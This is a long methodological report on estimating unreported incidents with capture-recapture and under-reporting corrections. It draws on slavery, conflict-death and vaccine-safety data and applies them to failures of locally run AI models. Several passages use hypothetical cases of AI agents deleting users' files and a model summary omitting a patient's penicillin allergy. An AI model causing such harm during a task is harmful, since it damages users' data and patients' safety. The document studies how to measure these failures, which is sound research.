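In 2014 the UK government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in the country in 2013. The estimate was based on lists from police forces, charities, local authorities and others, which together contained 2,744 people. It was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015, and researchers later applied the method in several other countries.

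In 2019 Whitehead and colleagues called the method unreliable for this purpose. Vincent and colleagues, some of whom had written the main slavery studies, replied that the critics had misunderstood it. According to Binette and Steorts, the two sides disagreed about whether the assumptions were sound, whether small changes in the data greatly changed the results, and whether the estimates were accurate. Epidemiologists had argued over almost the same points twenty years earlier. In the 1820s the statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave up a similar method after a critic questioned its assumptions.

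Much of the difficulty comes from how few victims were on more than one list:

| Data | Recorded victims | On more than one list |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2013 | 2,744 | 221 (8.1%) |
| Netherlands, 2010–2015 | 8,234 | 431 (5.2%) |
| New Orleans, 2016 | 185 | 12 (6.5%) |
| Western United States, 2016 | 345 | 23 (6.7%) |
| Australia, 2015–2017 | 414 | 69 (16.7%) |

In Kosovo, by comparison, 27% of the recorded killings were on more than one list. In New Orleans, 12 cases were on more than one of the five lists, and those cases had to provide evidence about ten possible pairwise interactions between lists.

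Silverman, the statistician who produced the UK estimate, provides some of the best evidence for the critics. *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) compares several ways of choosing interactions on the same data. Merging the two smallest of the six Dutch lists raised the estimate from 60,300 victims to 146,000 when interactions were added step by step, but lowered it from 150,300 to 49,100 under a latent class model. For the eight original New Orleans lists, a strict threshold for adding interactions gave about 1,000 victims, while the conventional 5% threshold gave 3,400 and an interval with no upper limit.

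When two lists share no cases, the best-fitting interaction between them is minus infinity on the logarithmic scale. Ordinary software stops at some large negative number with an enormous standard error, which can make the interaction look insignificant. Chan and colleagues found this with two Dutch lists of 1,348 and 742 victims that had nobody in common. The software gave a p-value of 0.994, but a correct calculation gave 0.00002, which is strong evidence that victims on one list were less likely to be on the other.

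The UK estimate was more robust. Silverman estimated between 11,000 and 14,200 victims when he merged lists, left one out or changed the threshold for adding interactions. His new method, which shrinks weakly supported interactions toward zero, gave about 12,300. But one group of models gave far higher totals, and one of these models ranked best on a standard criterion for choosing between models. The group of high estimates disappeared when he removed reports from the general public, some of which were too vague to match reliably. Binette and Steorts found that a tiny change in another program's threshold widened its interval from 10,000–15,000 victims to 10,000–30,000.

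Supporters can also point out that surveys often cannot reach slavery victims, so the practical alternative may be no estimate at all. Tests on parts of the data with a known total were fairly encouraging. The methods also tend to agree, but Binette and Steorts show that agreement is weak support when few people appear on more than one list. In New Orleans and the western United States, the data contained so little evidence about interactions between the lists that all the methods fell back toward treating the lists as independent.

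On balance, the critics were right about precision. The published UK range of 10,000 to 13,000 allowed for chance within one model but not for uncertainty about which model to use. The data still support the broader conclusion that recorded cases were a minority, since almost every model gives a total several times the number recorded. For New Orleans, even a rough total depends on assuming that eight organizations found victims independently. Binette and Steorts recommend that analysts report how the estimate changes with each arbitrary setting and justify the identifying assumption by how each organization finds its cases.

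### Deaths in Guatemala, Gaza and the Mediterranean

Larger lists reduce chance error, but the estimate still depends just as much on the identifying assumption. *Counting the uncounted* (Hjort, 2026) uses three lists of people killed in Guatemala between 1978 and 1995. Together they name 47,803 people, 5,868 of them on more than one list. Treating the lists as independent gives a total of 138,576 but fits the counts badly. Hjort's preferred model adds one adjustment for people on all three lists and another for people on the third list alone. It gives a total of 127,314, with an interval of 124,341 to 130,415.

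That interval is only about 5% wide, yet the standard three-list formula, applied to the same seven counts, gives about 347,000 unseen deaths, compared with 79,511 in Hjort's model. Its total is about 395,000. The formula also reproduces the seven counts exactly, so the preferred model's fit cannot rule it out. The narrow interval is misleading unless we know enough about how the three organizations gathered names to choose between the two.

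*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) estimated deaths in the Gaza conflict from October 7, 2023 to June 30, 2024, using three lists in which some personal details were missing. The method let the chance of being recorded vary with characteristics such as age and sex, and assumed no three-way interaction between the lists among people with the same characteristics. The estimate was 59,441 deaths, with an interval of 50,708 to 68,173. This is about 26% above the official figure and 10% below an earlier estimate from the same lists, which had filled in the missing details before estimating the total.

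The method assumes that, among people who appear on the same lists and share the same other details, whether a detail is missing doesn't depend on its value. That may be reasonable for age in a death record, but it is less reasonable for the severity of an AI incident, because people who report a serious harm usually describe it more fully.

These examples all count people. AI incidents are more like shipwrecks, since one may harm a single user and another thousands. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* accounts for this variation by sorting incidents into hidden groups, each with a typical death toll and its own chance of being reported by international organizations, governments, charities or the media. The mix of groups can change every half-year. The model then estimates how many incidents in each group all four sources missed and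 draws a death toll for each missed incident.

The records contain 1,562 deadly incidents and 25,712 deaths from 2014 to 2025. The study estimates that the true totals are 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. The records include an estimated 53% to 72% of incidents but 62% to 81% of deaths, because small incidents are more likely to go unrecorded. Multiplying the estimated number of incidents by the average of 16.5 deaths per recorded incident would have ignored this difference and inflated the death toll to about 36,000 to 49,000.

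The model allows up to 100 hidden groups, but four lists alone could support only two, so any further groups depend on the death tolls and the prior assumptions. All four lists come from one database, whose staff noted which sources had reported each incident. If the staff stopped looking once they had confirmed an incident, a source may appear to have missed an incident that it did report. The study acknowledges that it can estimate only the incidents this database failed to document.

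### What AI incident lists would need

Dividing the AI Incident Database in the same way would probably fail. An analyst could sort the reports behind each entry into news, court files, research and users' posts, but the database depends so heavily on the press that few entries would lack a news report. If every entry had one, three of the seven cells in a three-list table would be empty because of how the editors work, and the formula could not be calculated.

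Lists from separate organizations that learn of failures in different ways would be better. For deleted files, these could be a combined news list, the issue trackers, and the records of insurers or data-recovery companies. For the clinic's missed allergy, they could be staff incident reports, pharmacists' records of stopped prescriptions, and malpractice claims. At least one list should record harms whether or not anyone blames a model, because otherwise the estimate will again cover only the failures that people recognize. A data-recovery company hears from customers who have lost files even if they don't suspect an agent, though somebody would still have to examine the computer to find the cause.

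The lists would also have to be large. If every count in the deleted-files example were ten times higher, giving 1,800 different incidents of one kind with 80 on all three lists, the 95% interval for unseen cases would run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the estimate. With about 630 incidents and 28 on all three lists, the interval would run from half the estimate to double. Each entry would need enough detail for the analyst to match it across all three sources. It would also need a measure of severity, such as the money lost or the number of people affected, so that the analyst could make separate estimates or model the size of unseen incidents.

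With a fourth list, the analyst could allow for two hidden groups, or check how much the estimate changes after leaving out each list in turn. But a fourth list would also spread the same incidents over 15 combinations instead of seven, so it is worth adding only if it shares many incidents with the others. Current sources seem likely to provide at most a few dozen incidents for local models, with single-digit overlaps. With so little data, the analyst should publish the table of counts and leave blank the cell for incidents that appear on no list.

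## How the estimates fare when the true count is known

Nobody knows the true number of unreported incidents, so estimates of it can't be checked directly. Researchers have instead tested capture-recapture on computer logs, software defects and errors in data, where a separate record gives the true count. One measure of success is interval coverage, the share of trials in which the stated interval contains the true count. For a sound 95% interval, this should be about 95 trials out of 100. Coverage has to be judged together with width, because an interval from the number of recorded events to infinity would always contain the true count.

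### Agent actions that no log recorded

Theodoro ran the live test closest to the problem of unreported incidents. Two programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents handling tickets, while a ledger that the estimator never read counted every action. Three other records were incomplete: an activity log from the programs that made the calls, another from the servers that received them, and the end state, meaning what the system contained and had sent out when the run was over.

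Partway through each two-minute run, the test system shut down the relays that carried both activity logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. The software ran on its default settings, and no one chose which entries it lost. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in none of the three records.

The estimate used the two-list formula, with the combined activity logs as one list and the end state as the other. Its interval, widened to allow for records that disappear together, contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of timing faults and other technical problems. If those 23 count as failures, coverage is 269 of 300, just under 90%.

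Theodoro had decided in advance that the test would succeed only if coverage was above 90% after allowing for chance. The result meets that standard only when the excluded runs are left out, which reduces the total from 300 to 277. The exclusions probably did not make the result look better, because most of the faults occurred when the laptop running the test went to sleep or was on battery power. Twenty of the excluded runs left a full record, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of them. The repeated use of the same 216 sessions is a more serious limitation, because it means the runs provide less evidence than the same number of separate trials would.

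The estimate typically missed the true count by about 4 actions, while a plain count of everything in the three records was typically 22 short. An ordinary symmetrical interval around Chapman's estimate contained the true count in 250 of the 277 runs. An ordinary interval from a log-linear model with automatically selected interactions between the records contained it in 237.

### Two logs that fail together

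Without the end state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. One activity log missed an average of 19% of actions and the other 30%. If they had lost records independently, about 6% of actions would have been missing from both, but 17% were, because each outage removed the same stretch of time from both logs. The logs agreed well for the rest of the run, which made them look nearly complete. In an average run, 56 actions were missing from both logs, but the estimate added fewer than two.

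The end state had gaps of its own, but an outage had no effect on what it showed. Added up over all 277 runs, the counts were:

| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one activity log | 46,294 | 30,323 |
| In neither activity log | 9,223 | 6,252 |

The formula estimates the last cell as 9,223 × 30,323 / 46,294, or about 6,041, which is close to the true 6,252. It works here because the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others.

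That balance held on average but not in every run. The odds ratio that would have made the estimate exact was below 0.83 in a quarter of the runs and above 1.29 in another quarter. Theodoro also allowed for a range of odds ratios, much as Sun and colleagues propose. With a range of 1 to 1.5, the ordinary interval contained the true count in 271 runs, up from 250, but its average width grew from 24 actions to 40. Theodoro picked that range after seeing the results, so it is an illustration, not a recommended setting.

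### Failures that the output did not reveal

In earlier experiments, Theodoro started from complete logs of live agents in two settings, a back-office queue and an infrastructure queue, and simulated the loss of records. A log-linear model then estimated the total from three logs. The coverage of its 95% intervals depended heavily on how the records went missing and how the analyst matched them:

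| Simulated condition | Back-office queue | Infrastructure queue |
|---|---|---|
| Records lost one at a time, exact identifiers | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| Records matched by content | 89.3% | 40.1% |
| 20% more loss among actions the end state cannot show | 18.7% | not reported |
| Runs of 12 consecutive actions lost together | 55.9% | 80.2% |
| Each session has its own loss rate, shared by all three logs | 43.2% | 12.4% |

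Matching records by content fails when different actions have the same effect, because the analyst links records of separate actions. Few actions in the live test were alike, and matching without trusted identifiers gave the same coverage as matching with them. Even with clean identifiers, coverage fell to 9.4% when 5% of the entries in all three logs were duplicated.

Uneven loss did the most damage relative to its size. Raising the loss rate by a tenth for actions that the end state could not show reduced coverage to 64.7%, and raising it by a fifth reduced coverage to 18.7%. The intervals barely widened, so these estimates looked as precise as the good ones. With the loss rate raised by four-fifths, coverage recovered to 90.7%, but only because the average interval had grown from 39 actions to 1,903, which made the estimates visibly useless.

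When records disappeared in blocks, adjusting the interval for differences between sessions restored coverage to 95% in the back-office queue and 99% in the infrastructure queue, but made the interval two and a half to three times as wide. The same adjustment helped little when all three logs lost more records in some sessions than in others, with coverage of 49.5% and 17.4% in the two queues, respectively.

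The model's output contained no warning in any of these failures. Theodoro concludes that an analyst has to judge whether the method is suitable by examining how each log is produced and what could make several logs lose the same records.

### Defects that inspectors missed

Software engineers have used the same idea since the 1970s. Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones remained. Critics objected that planted defects are easier to find than real ones. Another early method compared the defects found by two testers. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), researchers have applied capture-recapture since 1992 to inspections, in which several people read the same document separately.

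*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared such estimates with known numbers of defects. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected requirements documents, including a 17-page cash machine specification containing 29 defects and a 16-page parking garage specification containing 27. For a given team size, the researchers calculated an estimate for every possible combination of inspectors.

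The estimates were usually too low. No model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, even the better one was typically off by more than 27%. With four or more, the best models were typically off by 5% to 16%. These models allowed for some defects being easier to find than others. Allowing for differences in skill between inspectors helped less, perhaps because all of them were experienced. Some alternative formulas were closer on average but occasionally gave extreme overestimates.

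Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimation, which they attribute to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tested raising each new estimate by the average shortfall in past inspections and found that this correction had theoretical limitations, which the data confirmed. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, observe that most studies in the field had examined only the estimates and not their confidence intervals.

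Inspections are an easier case than incident reports because every inspector reads the whole document, works separately and looks for defects. The known totals may also be incomplete, since the defects counted in NASA's own specifications were the ones people found in later stages of development. If some were never found, the estimates fell short by more than was measured.

### False entries and faulty links

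A few false entries can distort an estimate by more than their own number. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, estimated how many errors remained in datasets after paid online workers had checked them. The standard formulas estimate the number of unseen errors from the errors that few workers found, and a correct record flagged by mistake usually looks like one of these. Chung and colleagues got more stable results by tracking how often the majority verdict on a record changed.

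Incident lists have the same weakness. In the earlier example of three lists of deleted-file incidents, 130 cases were on only one list and 42 were on two, and Chao's formula gave a minimum total of 314. If 13 of the 130 were false, the correct minimum would be 276, so the false entries would have added 38 to the total.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers were trying to shorten the proof by removing unused parts. For a sample of 1,000 files, the compiled proof gave a complete list of the 74,660 cases in which a file used something defined in another. A simple text search returned 14,704 cases, of which 12,025 were real. The two-list formula gives 74,660 × 14,704 / 12,025, or about 91,300, which is 22% too high. The false matches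 account for the entire error, even though the search found only 16% of the real cases.

Takamatsu and colleagues point out that this result follows from algebra. When one list is complete, gaps in the other cannot bias the estimate, so the comparison does not test how well the method works with two incomplete lists. It does show how many false matches a plausible search can produce. A more careful search still missed 40,949 cases, some of which leave no trace in the text, so two text searches would both miss them.

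Linkage errors can be equally damaging when the lists are long. In simulations by Dasylva and colleagues, a two-list estimate that ignored these errors was 4% to 6% too low. In one scenario, the bias was more than 40 times the standard deviation of the estimate. The long lists made an ordinary 95% interval so narrow that it would almost never have contained the true count.

### AI reviewers with shared blind spots

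Several language models could serve as separate lists, since each can review thousands of items cheaply. Theodoro cites an estimate of security-audit completeness that treats each of several ways of auditing a web application as a list. The independence of such lists depends on whether the reviewers miss different things.

*QuiLL* (2025) tested language models on known software vulnerabilities and found that nearly all of them correctly explained some of the same flaws, while no model correctly explained several others. An estimate of the total based on the models' overlap would probably leave out the flaws that no model explained.

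In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models carried about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent ones. Adding models from other companies would not by itself supply the independent lists that capture-recapture needs.

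Research on label errors has so far produced more reliable minimums than totals, because the capture-recapture study mentioned earlier had very wide intervals. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), models relabeled the items in several test datasets, and experts settled disagreements with the original labels. The paper estimated that at least 3% of the labels in one dataset and 15.8% in another were wrong. This check could miss errors that the models repeated, because those would not have caused a disagreement.

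For security reviews, a true count to test against is hard to find. The security company Snyk has a benchmark with repeated reviews of ten small JavaScript applications, which would suit an overlap estimate. But its 44 reference findings come from the company's own scanner, which may have missed flaws too.

### From agent logs to incident reports

Theodoro's 97% coverage doesn't show how often an interval for AI incidents would contain the true count. Software stamped an identifier on each call in the activity logs, and incident reports have no such identifier. Half of all actions appeared both in an activity log and in the end state, which gave the formula about 167 matches in an average run, while public lists of local-model incidents might have ten matches.

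Dependence between lists also causes a larger error when most events are unseen. An odds ratio of 1.29 would have made the estimated total in the live test about 1.5% too low, because so few actions were missing from every record. In the two-list example of deleted files, with 120 cases on issue trackers, 25 in the news and 10 on both, the simple formula gives 300. At the same odds ratio, the correct total would be 348, so the estimate would be 14% too low.

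The need for a different kind of record does carry over. For the clinic's missed allergy, patient charts are the closest equivalent to the end state, but they would help only if unreported cases appeared in them as often as reported ones. That is doubtful, since mild reactions are likely to be missing from both charts and complaints. In Theodoro's simulations, a much smaller imbalance was enough to make the intervals unreliable.

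Incident reports can also go missing in blocks. A volunteer-run database may miss a whole month of incidents if its editors take that month off, and a complaints website may be offline for a week. An analyst should compare the overlap between sources month by month and widen the interval if the overlap varies more than chance would explain.

Analysts could test the method on data with a known total before applying it to real reports. An insurer that had investigated every claim of one kind could supply such a file. The analyst would copy it, delete entries to mimic what news outlets and issue trackers are expected to miss, and record how often the estimated interval contained the original total. If the interval usually missed that total when the lists shared about ten entries, that would be reason enough not to publish an estimate from the real lists. Success would be weaker evidence, because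 real reports may go missing in ways the analyst did not think to simulate.

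## Correcting for under-reporting as drug and vaccine surveillance does

Capture-recapture needs at least two lists with enough entries in common. Drug and vaccine regulators often have only one large file of reports, and they correct its counts with outside evidence of how many events go unreported. They can also detect problems without knowing that number. Both approaches matter for local AI models, because an analyst may well have only one usable list.

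Most of these files come from spontaneous reporting, in which a system collects the reports people choose to send and doesn't search for other cases. *Safety monitoring in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Shimabukuro, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) describes how this works for US vaccines. Anyone can report to VAERS, and it accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the event. From 2011 to 2014 it received about 30,000 US reports a year, 38% of them from health professionals, 30% from manufacturers and 14% from patients and parents.

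### Dividing by the reporting fraction

The correction compares the number of reports per dose with the number of cases per dose in a reference population, where researchers can find nearly every case, reported or not.

**reporting fraction = reported rate / reference rate**

**estimated total = reports / reporting fraction**

Dividing by the fraction is the same as multiplying by its inverse, the multiplier. A reporting fraction of 25% gives a multiplier of 4.

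*The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) calculates reporting fractions for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The comparison rate came from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccinations to the health records of about nine million members of US healthcare organizations. After the 2009 H1N1 influenza vaccine, neurologists who reviewed these records accepted 9 cases in 1,480,135 doses, or 6.08 per million. VAERS had 86 reports for 64.6 million doses, or 1.33 per million. Dividing 1.33 by 6.08 gives a reporting fraction of 22% and an estimated total of about 393 cases among the 64.6 million doses.

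The number of reports cancels out of that total, leaving 6.08 cases per million multiplied by 64.6 million doses. A reporting fraction is useful only when an analyst applies it to reports from another group, year or product that has no reference. The analyst then has to assume that people there report the same share of cases.

That assumption can fail even for one vaccine and one illness. Miller and colleagues compared three groups with the same reference rate:

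| People vaccinated against H1N1 | Reports | Reports per million doses | Reporting fraction | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population, first four months | 86 | 1.33 | 22% | 4.6 |
| Military men aged 17–44 | 5 | 3.35 | 55% | 1.8 |
| Civilian men aged 17–44 | 8 | 0.93 | 15% | 6.5 |

With these multipliers, 100 reports could correspond to between 180 and 650 cases. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's reporting policy may explain its high reporting fraction. The reference rate covers all ages, so it may also fit the younger men poorly. If their true rate were half the reference rate, the reporting fractions would be 31% for civilians and an impossible 110% for the military.

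Chance adds more uncertainty because there were only nine reference cases. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2.8 to 11.5 per million, so the reporting fraction for the whole population could be anywhere from 12% to 48%, and the total from 180 to 750. The paper also estimates that VAERS received 64% of Guillain-Barré cases after human papillomavirus vaccination, but that figure depends on a single reference case in 2.8 million doses.

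### From two-thirds to one in 16,600

Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, usually starts soon after an injection, so people can easily connect it with the vaccine. Yet Miller and colleagues found that the share of cases reported to VAERS ranged from 13% to 76% across seven vaccines. The 13% figure was for influenza vaccines in general, and the 76% figure was for the 2009 pandemic influenza vaccine, when health agencies were urging people to report. The estimates also depended on how reports were counted. For one pneumonia vaccine, the share was 13% when reports had to meet a case definition or include a doctor's diagnosis, and 27% when every report with a matching search term counted.

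Reporting fractions tend to be lower for drug reactions. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%, which gives multipliers of about 6 to 50. In general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions.

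Minor harms can go almost entirely unreported. *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States* cites a count of 95 headaches in VAERS among 665,000 vaccinated people. Researchers who actively followed just 526 vaccinated military personnel also found 95 headaches. Another VAERS count was at least 110 headaches among 38,885 civilians, a rate 20 times as high as in the first VAERS count.

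*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) reports an even larger gap. Employees of the drugs' manufacturer conducted the study. The company had received 75 spontaneous reports of reactions to its glaucoma drops from sales of 195 million daily doses. When staff telephoned 246 patients in Peru, they learned of 94 reactions in about 14,800 daily doses.

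| Event | Share reported | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Polio caused by the oral vaccine | 68% | 1.5 |
| Anaphylaxis after seven vaccines | 13–76% | 1.3–7.7 |
| Drug reactions, median of 37 studies | 6% | 17 |
| Rash after measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | Under 1% | Over 100 |
| Headache after smallpox vaccine, first count | 0.08% | 1,260 |
| Reactions to glaucoma drops | 0.006% | 16,600 |

The last multiplier would be badly wrong for severe reactions. All 94 reactions found by telephone were mild, mostly eye irritation, whereas the 75 spontaneous reports included 16 moderate reactions and 2 severe ones. Multiplying the 2 severe reports by 16,600 would give about 33,000 severe reactions, although the telephone survey found none. An analyst should therefore calculate a separate reporting fraction for each level of severity. Small fractions also need precise measurement, because using 2%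 instead of 4% doubles the estimated total.

### Why people do not report

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals fail to report. In 56 of them, professionals did not know what or how to report, or believed that only serious or unexpected reactions counted. Lack of time, effort or interest appeared in 55, fear of a lawsuit in 19, and the belief that reporting was someone else's job in 12. These are counts of studies, so they don't measure how many missing reports each reason explains. The clinic whose model left out a penicillin allergy could have all four reasons for not reporting it.

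A duty to report helps only if people know about it and follow it. German doctors have a professional duty to report suspected drug reactions, but only 43% of general practitioners in one survey knew about it (cited in Graeff, Wehler and colleagues, 2025, *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*). Reporting rules also change the mix of reports. According to Shimabukuro and colleagues, 7% of US reports to VAERS were serious, compared with 48% of reports from abroad. Manufacturers send nearly all the foreign reports, and the law requires them to report an event only if it is both serious and unexpected. An analyst who ignored this rule could wrongly conclude that vaccines are far more dangerous abroad.

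Spontaneous reports also overrepresent some people and products. Graeff and colleagues compared 2,022 German spontaneous reports with 2,215 drug reactions that trained staff had recorded in four hospital emergency departments. People aged 80 or over made up 11% of the spontaneously reported cases and 27% of the emergency cases. Older people's greater need for emergency care may explain part of that gap. The spontaneous reports often concerned drugs that were new or in the news.

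Publicity can change reporting within weeks. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found an average of 6 reports of adverse reactions a month before any media coverage, about 26 during newspaper coverage and 79 during television coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Multiplying the total reports by a fixed 17 to correct for under-reporting would have produced an estimated rise from about 100 reactions a month to over 1,300.

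MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects experience them or blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. Their data cannot separate this from a greater willingness to report real reactions. A news story about AI agents deleting files could similarly lead users to report more real incidents, and lead some to blame an agent for files they had deleted by mistake.

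### A multiplier of 41

Steve Kirsch, a critic of COVID-19 vaccines, claimed in 2022 that the vaccines had killed 410,000 Americans. Science Feedback's *VAERS death reports don't prove COVID-19 vaccines killed hundreds of thousands* traces the figure to 10,000 reported deaths multiplied by 41. The multiplier probably came from an analysis that compared anaphylaxis at one hospital with anaphylaxis reports in VAERS.

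Deaths are easier to notice than allergic reactions, so people probably report a larger share of them. Healthcare providers also had to report every death after a COVID-19 vaccination, whatever the cause. The 10,000 reports therefore included deaths that would have happened anyway, and the calculation multiplied those by 41 too. Even for anaphylaxis, the factor was well above the 1.3 to 8 found for earlier vaccines.

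There is little basis for applying the median reporting rate from drug safety, 6%, to AI. It would turn 30 reports of a local model's failures into an estimate of 500 incidents, and the middle half of the results in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* would give a range of about 170 to 1,500. The true rate could be far below 2%, because local AI lacks most of the standard forms, legal duties and trained reporters that drug safety has. An analyst without a suitable reference rate can instead state what reporting rate a conclusion requires. With 30 genuine reports, for example, the total exceeds 1,000 only if people report fewer than 3% of incidents.

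### Unusual proportions of reports

Disproportionality analysis compares the mix of reports about one product with the mix about others. It needs neither a reporting fraction nor the number of users. Suppose a database holds these reports about local models:

| | Deleted files | Other incidents | Share about deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 170 | 15% |
| All other models | 50 | 950 | 5% |

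The proportional reporting ratio is 15% / 5%, or 3. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule that a combination is worth investigating if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Here the statistic is about 25. If Model A's users had reported every kind of incident a tenth as often, there would have been 3 reports of deleted files and 17 others, and the ratio would still have been 3.

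The ratio does change if publicity affects one kind of incident more than others. If a news story doubled the reports of Model A deleting files to 60, the ratio would rise to 5.2 with no change in the model's behavior. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, calls this notoriety bias. Many reports about another product can lower the ratio, as *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* warns. If a different model's failure led to 500 more reports of deleted files, Model A's ratio would drop to 0.4 and the warning would disappear.

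A model that failed ten times as often in every way could have the same ratio as a safe one, because the ratio depends only on proportions. Cutroneo and colleagues criticize published studies that use these ratios to calculate how common a reaction is or to rank drugs by risk. The proper use of the ratios is to select groups of reports for experts to read. For AI, an analyst could compare reports about local copies with reports about the hosted version of the same model, to find failures that make up an unusually large share of the local reports.

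### Comparing reports with a background rate

Some harms also happen without the product. An observed-versus-expected analysis compares the number of reported cases with the number that would have occurred anyway:

**expected cases = doses × length of the risk period × background rate**

RotaShield, the first US rotavirus vaccine, shows that incomplete reports can still be informative. Shimabukuro and colleagues describe how, within nine months of its approval in August 1998, the number of bowel obstructions reported in the week after vaccination approached the number expected by chance. Because VAERS receives reports of only some cases, this suggested that the true number was well above normal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended its recommendation, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

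The same reasoning could work for missed allergies. Suppose doctors who read referral letters themselves overlook a recorded allergy and prescribe the drug once in every 20,000 letters. If local models summarize 2 million letters, the expected number of such errors is 100 even if relying on the summaries is no worse than reading the letters. If people report half of all errors and there are 90 reports, the true number is 180, or 80% more than expected. But 10 reports could mean either that the models are safer than doctors or that they lead to twice as many errors and people report 5% of them.

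This calculation requires a reliable background rate and the number of summaries, which the developer of a local model rarely knows. It also requires reports of every allergy error that follows a summary, whether or not anyone blames the model. For harms that cannot happen without AI, the expected number is zero, so the comparison adds no information.

Wrong background rates can cause false alarms. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested comparisons with background rates on health problems that vaccines don't cause. Most analyses overestimated the risk, and depending on the setup, they wrongly flagged 20% to 100% of the pairings of a vaccine with one of these problems. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

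Experience with COVID-19 vaccines was also disappointing. The European Medicines Agency required manufacturers to run these comparisons, initially every month. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the comparisons led to no new safety findings. Serradell and colleagues work for vaccine manufacturers, so they have an interest in doing less of this work, but their examples of bad inputs are convincing. One regulator asked a company to include sepsis in its count of a rare inflammatory syndrome. The syndrome affects at most 2 in 100,000 children a year after infection with the virus, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 in 100,000 adults, so nobody could interpret the result. The paper recommends using the method to examine suspected problems more closely rather than to search for new ones.

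### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled case series uses only people who had the event. It compares how often the event happened during a risk period, such as the three weeks after a vaccination, with how often it happened to the same people at other times. *Evaluation of Intussusception After Oral Monovalent Rotavirus Vaccination in South Africa* used this design to study bowel obstruction without needing healthy children for comparison. Fixed characteristics, such as sex or a lasting predisposition, cannot distort the result, but characteristics that change over time still can. For example, *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* notes that the risk of bowel obstruction depends strongly on an infant's age.

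A data-recovery company could provide the cases for a study of local agents. Suppose 100 of its customers have each lost files once, and records on their computers show that an agent was running for 10% of the time the computers were in use. If 40 losses happened while the agent was running and 60 while it was not, losses were six times as frequent with the agent running: (40 / 10) / (60 / 90) = 6. At the rate observed without the agent, about 7 of the 40 losses would have happened anyway, so the agent may explain the other 33 or so.

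Under-reporting does not change the ratio as long as it is equally common in both periods. If only half the customers with lost files contact the company, 20 and 30 losses still give a ratio of 6. If customers are twice as likely to seek help when they suspect an agent, the ratio doubles to 12. This is why *Intussusception after Rotavirus Vaccine Introduction in India* specifies that its researchers found cases independently of vaccination status. The ratio could also be too high if people use agents mainly when reorganizing files, which is risky with or without AI.

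Past incidents can also affect later exposure. Doctors do not give more rotavirus vaccine to a child who has had a bowel obstruction, and a user may uninstall an agent after losing files. The South African and Indian studies used a version of the method that allows for this. The Indian study needed an estimated 160 cases to detect a doubling of risk after any dose, and 263 to detect a doubling after the first dose alone. There may be too few local AI incidents with exact times to detect anything but large effects.

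The design also cannot produce a total for the whole population. *Childhood Intussusception* points out that researchers can detect an increased risk this way without a background rate, but need one to calculate how many cases the vaccine causes. In the data-recovery example, the 33 losses are only those among the 100 customers studied.

### A hosted model as the reference

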